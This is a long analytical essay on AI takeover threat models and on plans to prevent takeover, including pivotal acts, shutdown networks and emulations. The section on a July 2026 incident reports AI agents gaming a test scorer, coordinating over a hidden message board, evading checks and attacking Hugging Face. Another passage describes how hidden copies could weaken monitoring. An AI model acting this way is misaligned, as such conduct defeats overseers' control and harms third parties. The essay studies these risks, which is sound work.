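Amodei imagines a similar population of much more capable AIs, which he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Each is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and can work alone for days or weeks, and millions of them can divide up a task as people would. He asks the reader to play national security adviser to a major state in about 2027, when 50 million such geniuses suddenly appear somewhere in the world, thinking ten times as fast as we do.

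That amounts to as much thinking as 500 million people do at normal speed, which is not far from Karnofsky's total. Amodei believes the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by force or through influence. He responds to the objection that its citizens have no bodies by arguing that they could control existing robots and vehicles and design new ones, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He does not think the country would necessarily choose to attack. He considers misaligned AI a real risk, but rejects the claim that training must produce AIs that seek power.

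Amodei's estimate supports Karnofsky's conclusion less than it seems to. A population that out-thinks every laureate might win through better ideas, so its success wouldn't show that ordinary skill is enough. But Amodei suggests a much earlier date, writing in 2026 that such AI could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

One reader found it suspicious that the dangerous population of AIs should be exactly the size of a country, when far larger and faster populations might follow. Another replied that the country-sized population would come first, so people would have to survive it before facing the larger ones. Similarly, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay remarked that AIs wouldn't stay at the human level for long, since nothing about that level would stop them from improving. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on their staying there, provided there are enough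 of them while they are at that level.

### Whether anyone needs so many copies

In 2022 a reader without specialist training tried to turn Karnofsky's essay into a scenario for 2036, and doubted that anybody could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager given a million extra staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before they could do anything useful. Miners or surveillance drones might be easy to direct in large numbers, but a thousand analysts would get in each other's way. The workers' inventions would then need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers. In pharmaceuticals this takes 10 to 15 years, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up.

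The reader mentioned that the problem might be avoidable because research may divide more easily than office work, AIs could supervise other AIs, and companies would have had years of practice with weaker systems. The problem also matters more to an employer of AIs than to AIs that want to overpower people, since those AIs don't need approval for a new drug. But they do need working equipment, which takes time to build whoever designs it.

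The same reader still found an AI takeover plausible, even with far fewer AIs than Karnofsky described. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, it would still cost between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. The reader thought a government would probably pay much of this out of fear of a rival government. It would put the AI in a fortified site with its own power supply, guarded against spies and missiles. The state would then have built Karnofsky's AI headquarters itself, and the AIs wouldn't have to trick anybody. A few thousand AIs inside such a site might be harder to remove than millions on rented servers.

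This makes the size of the AI population less important than it first appears. A population of 160,000 is too small to win by numbers alone, but it could still be dangerous if people had already given it weapons or protection.

### Power stations and chip factories

A different objection is that AIs need people to survive. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in today's world would probably kill itself too. It would need electricity from power stations that people run, with parts that people make. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, spread over many countries. Much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could practise all these skills before attacking, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying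 about its aims.

Commenters on Karnofsky's essay had argued about the same thing. One said that AIs wouldn't need a whole economy straight away, because they could use the existing stock of chips and scrap metal for perhaps thirty years while they learned to make their own. If chips last six years, the AIs would have to run about a fifth of them at a time and store the rest, assuming that stored chips don't degrade. An opponent answered that somebody would still have to drive and refuel the lorries, staff the power stations and run a robot factory. He guessed that this would take at least many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. He thought current robots were very far from able to do the work.

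A commenter on the AI Impacts article complains that its author never tried to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so missed some obvious partial solutions. The complaint seems fair, but the article's objection still works against one version of the threat, in which everybody dies without warning, unless the AIs have prepared for it or don't care whether they survive. The objection is weaker against Karnofsky, who counts humanity as defeated if AIs enslave or contain it, because defeated people could go on running the power stations. AI Impacts replies that the AIs would need the cooperation of a very large and scattered group of specialists, which is much harder to get than the help of a few useful allies.

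The AIs' dependence on people also gives people time. If AIs have to build robots and factories before they could defeat humanity and keep running without it, people have a better chance of noticing and acting.

### Whether the AIs would work together

Karnofsky's scenario depends on AIs controlled by rival companies and governments taking the same side. He argues that these rivals can't protect us by keeping one another in check if their AIs share aims that differ from ours and coordinate against us, because the only balance of power that matters then is between AIs and people. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the AIs would share aims and coordinate, which is the point in dispute.

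A commenter on LessWrong objected that companies will use AIs to watch their other AIs, so AIs with different owners are unlikely to unite. Karnofsky replied that this assumed powerful methods of controlling AI, which nobody should take for granted, and that his essay was only about what AIs could do if they tried. The commenter answered that his argument didn't depend on such methods. He thought nearly anything that helps AIs trust one another would also help their overseers. For example, Karnofsky's essay had suggested that AIs could coordinate by email. The commenter asked whether a person couldn't then pose as an AI and ask about the plans, or simply read the mail. He thought that if AIs can easily conspire, people can probably inspect them more easily too, so a story that treats the two as unrelated is often unrealistic.

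Another commenter observed that slave revolts have usually failed, and that owners who know they have slaves take precautions. Karnofsky preferred a comparison with collisions between civilisations, which have often been disastrous for the weaker side. Neither comparison is strong evidence. Copies of one AI have more in common than any group of rebels did, but they run on machines that their owners can switch off.

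### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents coordinated against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, in a test of hacking skills, and intended them to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

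Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events during six days at OpenAI's offices. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier report supplied Karnofsky's inputs, and Hjalmar Wijk work for METR, which tests AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in under a week. One agent acted as organiser and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of a random sample of 30 agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over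 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours quickly joined in.

This is good evidence for one part of Karnofsky's argument. The investigators believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. If they are right, numbers made up for some lack of individual skill. Nobody planned the cooperation. The incident also bears on the commenter's question about email. The agents wrote messages that people could read, and investigators later read them with a lot of help from AI, but the attack went on for about two days before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

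The 700 agents were a long way from dominance. On Karnofsky's figures, the population would be about 450,000 times as large, and even the 160,000 copies from a present-day training run would outnumber them more than 200 to 1. The agents also didn't reach their own, much smaller goal of fooling the test's automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, they found no general way to fool it during the period under study, and they spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI had never installed. They sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and the investigators couldn't determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

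The agents also had no secure base, since they ran on OpenAI's hardware at OpenAI's expense. Early on 12 July, a large share of their runs ended at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. By that morning, the runs of all the attack's main coordinators that the investigators had identified were over, and activity fell sharply. OpenAI reports that agents got further into its own systems after 13 July, which the investigation didn't cover, so this account may understate what they achieved. But nobody has reported that they acquired money, territory or human allies. All the agents belonged to one company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether the AIs of rival companies would combine.

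TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable.

Cotra (2026) went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from the simpler kinds of cheating known six months earlier. A reader asked what the mechanism would be, and thought that most of the possibilities they listed, from nanotechnology to a sudden coup by robots, wouldn't be available within six months. Two days after publishing, Cotra explained that she expects agents will probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden group of copies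 running inside an AI company. Those copies could bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company would meanwhile hand over more and more of its work, until the group controlled AI development and governments depended on it.

Cotra's 50% is an impression, and it mostly measures what agents are inclined to do, since the features she lists are the scale of the misbehaviour, the cooperation, the ambition and the deceptiveness. The agents had indeed advanced a lot on those in six months. They still lacked most of what Karnofsky's appendix lists, beginning with the ability to keep running when somebody wants to stop them. In Cotra's route, people make up for this by supplying the hardware and the trust, much as a government supplies the fortress in the 2036 scenario.

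### Defeating people and protecting them

If Karnofsky is right, enough copies of a human-level AI, with the hardware to run them, would reach the dominance threshold without a scientific breakthrough, provided they cooperated and found somewhere safe to work. He doesn't discuss whether a laboratory could use such a population to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his argument doesn't easily extend to that case.

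The several hundred million copies he starts with could all belong to one developer. But in his main scenario, AIs then spread through the whole economy and those controlled by others join the attack, whereas a developer could rely only on its own AIs. Suppose that by then ten developers have AI populations of equal size. Together these AIs might be able to overpower humanity, but each developer would control a tenth of them, and the rest would be working for the people it wanted to stop. The world could therefore be well past the dominance threshold while no single developer is near the prevention threshold.

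The attackers in the scenario can also hide, earn money and wait for a good moment, whereas a laboratory that wants to protect the world has only as long as the lag lasts. It would have to search for even small rival projects on rented servers, since Karnofsky thinks one escaped AI could be enough to start a catastrophe. A loyal population of human-level AIs could do a lot of this work, for instance by guarding networks or checking how companies use their chips. But most of the networks and chips belong to others, so the laboratory would need the owners' permission, a government's authority or the power to act without either.

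## An AI defence network built by one laboratory or by many institutions

A laboratory that wants to protect the world with its own AIs needs access to other people's computers. Andrew Critch's worldwide shutdown system, sketched in Section 1, would give someone that access, and in 2022 he used it to argue that many institutions should build such a system together. His April post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticises the idea of a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals. His June post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, offers the pivotal process as the alternative. Neither post explains in much detail how the system would work, so commenters, including Yudkowsky, asked most of the practical questions.

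### What the plan does to the laboratory

Critch's April objections are mostly about the years before any pivotal act. He asks the reader to imagine building an institution in 2022 to find a way for itself, or for an ally chosen later, to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It would have to hire people who accept a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that these people wouldn't trust neighbouring institutions and would struggle to work with them in good faith, and that outsiders would then avoid the institution.

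He also expects trouble inside the laboratory. As it grows, its members no longer all know one another, and people move between institutions, so a sense of "us against the world" is harder to sustain. A new employee who disagrees with the official view starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. The June post adds that, from the chief executive's point of view, an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also slip out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the laboratory.

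If the team does get a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would then be hard to prevent rash decisions that make extinction more likely.

Other laboratories would react too, by hurrying and taking more risks, because they would see a contest whose winner controls the future and applies its own favoured theory of alignment. News of the plan would spread as staff changed jobs, and rivals might also fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them.

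Critch offers these as predictions and doesn't cite an institution where all of them came true. The internal problems seem likely in any organisation with a secret and aggressive purpose. Rivals, however, will fear the laboratory only if they believe it could carry out the act. A company that considers GPU-melting nanomachines science fiction won't worry about a competitor that hopes to build them. This fear would probably be strongest shortly before the act became possible, when careful work matters most.

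A later LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, makes a related case against MIRI's old plan for a small team to build a powerful AI. It argues that even if alignment were easy, a small team could never be justifiably confident enough to launch the AI. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which makes the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. The post adds that most of the world wouldn't have trusted MIRI with such power if they had known about the plan. This objection would hold even if the team got along well and no rival feared it.

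### The option the argument leaves out

Critch thinks it is fallacious to infer from "somebody has to stop the other projects" that "the first group with a safe AGI has to do it, using the AGI". He argues that the group doesn't have to use its AGI directly against other projects. It will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has an AGI, and it can demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them or hadn't been worried. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch doesn't want to leave the work to governments alone, and expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

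One EA Forum commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The commenter argued that people who talk about pivotal acts generally picture a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. In the commenter's view, their position comes from much greater pessimism about persuading anybody, not from a fallacy.

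That is a fair defence of the six-step argument in Section 1, which states the pessimism about coalitions as a premise. Critch's criticism applies to the shorter version he kept hearing, which omits that premise. When the premise is included, the dispute is about whether it is true.

Another commenter questioned the claim, which Critch accepts, that a careless project will eventually cause extinction if the first safe AGI leaves it alone. The commenter suggested that the leading project could make people harder to kill, for instance by deploying vaccines against new viruses. It could also deter attacks by promising to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, and help rivals reach compromises. But the commenter later acknowledged that a less cautious project might overtake the safe one, because safety takes time and money.

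Critch's optimism depends on people changing their minds. In an EA Forum comment, he writes that "as tech gets scarier" people should become easier to convince that it is dangerous. He thinks disasters involving cybersecurity or propaganda are already easy to imagine, and he urges anyone who has given up on persuading some group to try again before advocating "invasive pivotal acts". A year after the two posts, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he credited OpenAI with reducing the risk of extinction on balance. Its products were useful enough to spread and unreliable enough to worry people, so society could discuss AI in concrete terms. This gives some support to his claim that demonstrations change opinions, though public discussion falls far short of building a network of emitters.

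### Who may own the off switch

The April post separates two proposals. Idea A is that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that can be deployed widely and quickly. Idea B is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools. Critch supports Idea A because a weapon that affects only hardware is much better than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He rejects Idea B for the reasons already given, and also because people would have to worry that an AGI carrying out the attack, or merely prescribing it, is deceiving them or has aims that differ from theirs.

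Critch's two examples of an emergency are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". The second example means that Idea A includes destroying a country's property without its consent. Critch therefore objects to a private laboratory planning to use force, but not to force itself.

Critch also revised his wording about who should be in charge. He originally wrote of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a reader complained that "legitimate" suggested a class of officials using the word to attack anything they disliked. Critch called this his favourite feedback and replaced the phrase with one about "a broader base of consensual actors". So he wants agreement among many parties, which official approval alone wouldn't guarantee.

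### One network, built in two ways

The June post turns Idea A into the "AI immune system", the shutdown network from Section 1 that includes a hardened internet and emitters aimed at rogue AI agents. Building this network is a pivotal act if one institution imposes it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each supply a part.

He asks readers to assume that the finished system would make the world safe, though he admits that it needs many more details and improvements. It may also be insufficient because some dangers involve no rogue agent. His later post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* distinguishes losing control of AI from "extinction by industrial dehumanization", roughly an economy that comes to run without people. Emitters that detect rogue agents wouldn't help with that.

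Critch claims that the process is safer because it can go ahead piece by piece and would create less dangerous relations between laboratories and militaries. This is plausible. If the first country to install emitters found that they kept disabling hospitals, the others could wait for a better design, whereas if a laboratory switched on the whole network in one night, the fault would affect every country at once. But until the network was finished, a rogue AI could run in any country that hadn't yet joined.

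Critch's claim that the process is also easier is less convincing. He argues that it wouldn't keep raising alarm about a group that means to change the world drastically on its own, and that no laboratory would have to staff itself with people who think like villains. These reasons explain why the unilateral act is hard, but they don't make it easier to get a hundred governments to install the same equipment. Critch admits that reaching an outcome through many actors is usually harder, that this one involves "a ton of coordination problems", and that he isn't predicting success.

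Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts and agrees with it. Yudkowsky infers that anyone attempting a pivotal act needs a dangerous AI, while Critch takes the claim as a reason not to let any single actor attempt one.

### Yudkowsky asks who does the coercing

Yudkowsky had already dismissed Idea A in the discussion of the April post as obviously impossible in real life. He promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch achieved it. He suggested practising on a much simpler goal, banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

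His reply to the June post first asks whether "way more secure" means that superhuman AIs have rewritten every system so that nobody can break into it, even through flaws in the chips such as Rowhammer. (Rowhammer lets an attacker flip bits in one part of a computer's memory by repeatedly reading a neighbouring part.) He then asks how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He also asks whether AI drones would kill the leaders who resisted, to spare civilians, and who would control the drones. He says he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that Critch's version sounds milder only because it is vague.

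Critch could answer the question about security by specifying a standard, since the only problem there is vagueness. The question about refusal is more fundamental, because if the network works only when it covers every country, a process based on consent fails as soon as one country firmly refuses. The other states must then either tolerate the gap or use force.

The act and the process need not be equally bad, because a group of states that threatens a reckless country with sanctions is still different from a company that attacks all of them. A participant in another EA Forum debate cited limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as evidence that governments can manage such things. But Yudkowsky's reply does show that Critch can promise no more than "largely by consent".

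A commenter tried to pin down what the exchange had established. Critch says that some routes to a pivotal outcome stay entirely within the range of respectable policies, and Yudkowsky says that the immune system isn't such a route. From this a reader could conclude that nobody can currently name such a route or, much more strongly, that none exists. Yudkowsky's questions support only the weaker conclusion, because they are about one sketch, which its author had said was incomplete.

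### Detecting a rogue AI

A commenter who builds hardware and software systems thought Yudkowsky had made security sound too hard. To use Rowhammer, an attacker must know the exact hardware and software, get the target to run the attacker's code, and have minutes to days without interruption. The attack fails if the machine checks its memory often enough, or if three separate computers vote on each result. The commenter wrote that eight years after Rowhammer's discovery, researchers had reproduced it dozens of times but nobody had seen it used in a real attack.

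He concluded that engineers can already make some systems practically impossible to hack, such as the control computer of a satellite. These systems do one job, run code that nobody can alter remotely, and accept very little input from outside. Ordinary computers are harder to secure because their owners want to install programs and open web pages, and anyone who runs untrusted code will eventually suffer an attack. So people could harden part of Critch's internet now, but hardening all of it would require either a new kind of personal computer or much better software.

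The monitoring system is harder still, because it has to read whatever suspects send. In the engineer's sketch of a design, a group of computers would inspect the traffic, and each could report to a central supervisor only through a separate device that sends alerts in one fixed format. The supervisor would have no connection to the outside world. Each inspecting computer would also send the supervisor a signal about a hundred times a second, so that a crash would show up at once. A person would review each alert before anyone acted.

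An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers could still send a false alert in the correct format and perhaps direct the response at an innocent target. The system could also miss a rogue AI without being hacked. The engineer wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. He asked how the system would distinguish a rogue AI from human criminals, an intelligence agency, or researchers testing a company's defences.

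The reader he was debating set out four kinds of detector, each with its own problem:

| Detector | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate and quick to fire | It shuts down all the computers |
| Inaccurate and slow to fire | A rogue AI probably goes unnoticed |
| Accurate and never updated | Its builders must have solved a very hard problem permanently, without the newest AI |
| Accurate and often updated | An attacker can get in through the updates or the people who write them |

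Even a very accurate detector would make mistakes at this scale. If it watched two billion computers and wrongly flagged each one once in a million years on average, it would still raise about 2,000 false alarms a year. The harm from each would depend on the emitter. The engineer believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons rely on chemical warheads, in which case each false alarm would mean launching something like a missile, possibly from the United States into China or Russia.

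The agents behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own machines. An emitter could have stopped them only by wrecking part of OpenAI's data centre, and OpenAI could have ended the runs itself. Emitters make more sense against an AI whose owner has lost control of the machines or refuses to switch them off.

These objections count against the immune system whether one laboratory or many institutions build it, so they don't favour the unilateral act. A laboratory that imposed the network on its own would need the same detector and would have fewer people looking for faults in it.

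### Wentworth compares the odds

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted in the April discussion that a plan to act alone causes problems, but he objected that Critch listed them without comparing them to the problems of the alternative. He argued that the choice between aiming for a unilateral act and aiming for a multilateral one should depend on which lowers the chance of extinction more.

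Critch replied that people like Wentworth analyse the act without considering what leads up to it. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without causing fear and panic in other laboratories, and that those effects are themselves dangerous. Wentworth said he saw the point and had already allowed for everyone's reactions. He still thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", and that this outweighed all the other considerations.

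Wentworth argues directly against the multilateral process, estimating that it is at least a hundred times less likely to succeed than a unilateral act. If he is right, that nearly settles the argument, but the estimate is extreme and he doesn't derive it. It implies that a multilateral effort has less than a 1% chance of success, and if the unilateral act had only a 5% chance, the multilateral effort would have 0.05% or less. Yudkowsky, who also favours the unilateral route in principle, couldn't see how anybody would realistically get into a position to carry it out. Someone who shares that doubt has little reason to accept such a large ratio.

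A thought experiment illustrates Wentworth's general attitude. Someone has a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses, but official approval and distribution would take at least ten years, and many people would die in the meantime. Wentworth thinks this person should obviously release it. He sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains. He thinks people learn from stories that heroes never sacrifice one bystander to save ten, so they behave stupidly when they try to be good.

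The virus in the example works as advertised by stipulation. Critch worries that the makers of an AGI wouldn't know whether it worked as advertised, and that others would have good reason to doubt their claims. A closer comparison would be a virus whose inventors had tested it only on themselves.

### Bensinger on the cost of ruling acts out

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes. If the most promising plan turned out to be a process, he wrote, people should obviously choose it. He objected to searching only among processes, and gave four reasons:

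- He guesses that something local, discrete and act-like will be necessary, even if it is less extreme than melting GPUs.
- The problem is already very hard, so he doesn't want to narrow humanity's options further.
- He worries that people will design needlessly complicated plans, in which the many steps and actors hide the part that is supposed to save the world and make flaws harder to spot.
- He worries that the additional actors will bring design by committee and delays that ruin promising projects.

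Only the last two are objections to processes themselves, and the third is partly arithmetic. If a plan needs ten separate steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 35% chance, but this assumes that every step is essential. If ten countries each try to improve their network security, the world is better off even if some fail, whereas if ten countries have to install emitters so that no safe haven remains, all of them must succeed. Critch's proposal contains both kinds of work, and installing emitters is the more fragile part.

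Bensinger also pointed out that "safer" has two meanings. A policy can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US regulator prevented harm from unapproved tests by keeping people from using them, but the lack of testing led to far more harm. Likewise, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world, yet make the world's destruction more likely overall. Critch argues mainly for safety in the first sense. He touches on the second when he discusses how rivals react, but he doesn't show that the total risk goes down.

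Bensinger's last objection is that an additional committee could delay a careful project. He is glad to see the whole field slow down today, but once a careful project is building, aligning and deploying an AGI, he wants nothing to delay it except work that alignment requires. He expects careful projects to be much slower than less careful ones, and thinks that some AGI will destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless someone completes a pivotal act or process first. A delay could make the careful project too late, or tempt its members to save time by neglecting safety.

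This is a strong objection to consulting the world after the AGI exists. It is weaker against a process finished earlier, and Critch expects companies to start persuading outsiders before they have AGI. The objection also assumes that observers can tell which project is the careful one. Every laboratory in a race will claim to be that project, so a rule that exempts careful projects from delay would in practice exempt the most confident laboratory.

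A critic of Bensinger's thought that the idea of pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual improvements. His example was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If that means 20% of those not yet convinced, about a third of developers would remain unconvinced after five years, even if the process worked every year. That would still be too many if one careless developer is enough to destroy the world, so the process would have to end in rules that bind the rest. The critic attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether change comes smoothly or in jumps, but Bensinger rejected that explanation.

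The critic put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at around 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes, assuming the future is saved at all. He proposed that each side keep discussing the option it considers unlikely. If pivotal acts have even a 10% chance of being necessary, he argued, making them shameful to mention would mean giving up in the cases where they are needed. Critch would presumably reply that open discussion also does harm. One commenter said that advocating such acts makes decision-makers less willing to trust people who work on AI safety, whose influence depends on that trust.

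### Advice for whoever already has the power

Scott Alexander looked for a position between founding a company to carry out a pivotal act and refusing to carry one out in all circumstances. He proposed a norm that good people who happen to have an AI capable of a pivotal act should take the opportunity. He didn't expect this norm to speed up any race. He argued that bad people will seize power regardless, and that good people have no reason to race one another because they should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simple categories.

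The norm avoids the worst of Critch's staffing problem, since nobody has to recruit a team of saboteurs years in advance. But it works only if careful laboratories trust one another's methods. Critch suggested that they would race partly because each wants to apply its own theory of alignment, and a team that thinks a rival's theory will kill everybody won't willingly lose to that rival, however good the rival's intentions. If the norm were widely known, every government would also know that a successful laboratory may attack, so the norm would cause some of the fear that Critch attributes to the plan.

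Another commenter argued that a laboratory's original attitude to unilateral acts hardly matters once it has an aligned AGI. The AGI would either act independently and choose the best approach, or work as a tool whose owners would ask it what to do. If the laboratory had wrongly favoured or opposed unilateral acts, the AGI would persuade it to change its mind. Since everybody can foresee this, the commenter expected the laboratory's declared intentions to have no effect on the race.

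The conclusion about the race depends on whether rivals believe the AGI is aligned, and on what they believe it is aligned with. An AGI aligned with its owners may give advice that suits them. Rivals can't inspect it, and if they wait for its advice, it will be too late for them to defend themselves. So, as Critch says, they have strong reason to react to its future owners before then.

Someone else pointed out that a process might prevent anybody from building an autonomous AGI until people had solved alignment. The commenter agreed that this was possible, and said the debate should then be about whether the world can complete such a process before any laboratory can act alone. He doubted that it could, and thought a crash programme to solve alignment had a much better chance.

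### The AI capability the network needs

Much of the immune system requires labour more than exceptional intelligence. Engineers know how to harden single-purpose devices, and a collective of human-level AIs could do this for a very large number of them, checking old code and replacing what it couldn't repair. The emitters need factories, parts and time, and an AI can do little to speed up a government's procurement of weapons that other governments must agree to.

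How capable the detector must be, by contrast, depends on its opponent. If the opponents are rogue AIs about as capable as skilled people, defenders with similar AIs and far more hardware should have a good chance of finding most of them. A vastly superhuman AI would understand the detector better than human-level defenders do. As one commenter said, it could behave like an ordinary project until it was too strong to stop. It could also shield its computers from the pulses or forge the signals that report a successful shot. Defenders would then need a superhuman AI of their own.

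Bensinger asked what would happen once a personal computer could train an AGI capable of destroying the world. His opponent in the other EA Forum debate was more hopeful about this race. He expected governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals, so that their stronger AIs could contain the weaker ones that careless people built. On this view, the network would keep the dangerous AGI from getting resources and expose its plans, so it wouldn't have to prevent anyone from building it. That works only if the careful actors keep their lead, and if an AI a few years behind the best can't do irreparable damage before somebody notices it.

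The act and the process differ most in what it takes to install the equipment. A laboratory acting alone has to put emitters in countries that would treat them as an invasion, so it needs enough power to withstand their armed forces. Its prevention threshold is therefore at or above the dominance threshold, as with burning all GPUs. States that install the emitters themselves don't need this power, except against the few states that refuse to install them.

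A commenter on the April post described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one means needing more of the other. At the extremes, a person who could build an aligned AI of planetary size in a basement would need no politics, and an emperor of the whole world would need no AI. Every realistic plan falls between these extremes. Critch liked the comment and said he had considered writing about the best available combinations of doing good unilaterally and respecting other people's consent.

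If the commenter is right, the prevention threshold falls as more of the people who own the world's computers agree to cooperate. With their consent, a human-level collective might be enough to run the network, provided that the first rogue AIs are no stronger than that. The network must be working before an AI that can defeat humanity gets loose, so governments would have to pay for it and let it watch their computers based on evidence from weaker systems.

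## Fast emulations and automated researchers as human-level help

Rob Bensinger, who had urged Critch not to rule out pivotal acts, suggested one that he preferred to melting GPUs. A laboratory would use its AGI to make *whole-brain emulations*, computer simulations of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to think as those people do. It would then run thousands of copies of its best thinkers at very high speed. Bensinger thought this might make it realistic to monitor AGI projects worldwide and step in locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

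Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, wants large numbers of aligned AIs to do all kinds of useful work, with no decisive step. Bensinger's suggestion is a pivotal act, whereas Christiano's is closer to a pivotal process. Both rely on minds that are faster and more numerous than ours but need not be much smarter.

### Copying the best thinkers

Bensinger describes the emulation idea briefly and leaves out the engineering. The AGI would have to work out how to record a brain in enough detail, simulate it, and build computers fast enough to run the simulation. The laboratory would scan some volunteers, check that the copies still thought like the originals, and start thousands of them. The copies would then watch other AI projects and intervene when one came close to disaster.

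Emulations are attractive because the laboratory wouldn't have to trust an AGI with the open-ended part of the job. The AGI would do neuroscience and engineering, and copies of known people would decide whom to stop and how. Accurate copies should be about as trustworthy as the originals, at least at first. But nobody knows how centuries of experience inside a computer, or that much power, would change a person.

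Speed also helps less with the second half of the plan than with the first. To a copy running at 1,000 times normal speed, a one-day wait for an answer would feel like nearly three years. The copy could analyse everything it had access to, but it couldn't look inside a rival's data centre without the owner's permission or a break-in. Local intervention might mean phoning a regulator or sabotaging a training run, and Critch would count the sabotage as forcible however precisely the copies targeted it.

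In another version, the copies would think instead of keeping watch. A commenter on Critch's April post had heard of a plan to upload careful people and let them work on the problem for 1,000 years as they experience them. To fit that into a six-month lag, the copies would have to run 2,000 times as fast as a living brain. With a three-year lag, about 330 times as fast would be enough.

The usual objection is that anyone who can build emulations already has stronger AI. An emulated person is a program with human abilities, so hardware that can run an emulation can also run a human-level AI, and probably a better one, since the brain wasn't designed to run on computers. By then, the objection goes, some AI will have improved itself far beyond the human level.

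This doesn't quite refute Bensinger, whose plan starts with an AGI anyway. If only the leading laboratory owns computers that fast, it might have time to use them, but if anyone can buy them, a careless developer can use them to train a dangerous AI. One commenter suggested that a limited AI could design a special factory to make these computers, but thought that neuroscience was probably the bigger obstacle, that an AI good enough at it would have to be quite general, and that the whole scenario was rather silly.

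Another commenter proposed working up to human uploading in stages. A limited AGI would build a nanotechnological system for uploading living tissue without damaging it, starting with tissue from outside the brain or with very small brains. People would then use that system, without the AGI, on more and more complex animals and finally on humans. Unlike burning all GPUs, this plan would let the laboratory rehearse in steps where failures are visible and not fatal. But the commenter expected the necessary hardware to arrive too late. The plan also begins with nanotechnology, so the laboratory would need something close to vastly superhuman AI to create its human-level workforce.

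### An alignment textbook

Other readers hoped to get the research without emulating anyone. In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter imagined a future language model with the ability of ten copies of the leading mathematician Terence Tao working for 20 years on an AI alignment textbook, which experts would then check. The commenter thought this much work would probably solve alignment, and that it would be much harder for the model to slip a malicious error past the experts.

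The argument for the second claim is that people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics. An AI whose abilities all grew at the same rate should therefore surpass us at mathematics well before it surpassed us at lying. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The laboratory could reset the model, ask for another textbook, and compare the two books. It could also switch off parts of the model to see how the text changed, or ask the model to write papers by imaginary researchers who had discovered a malicious proof in the first book.

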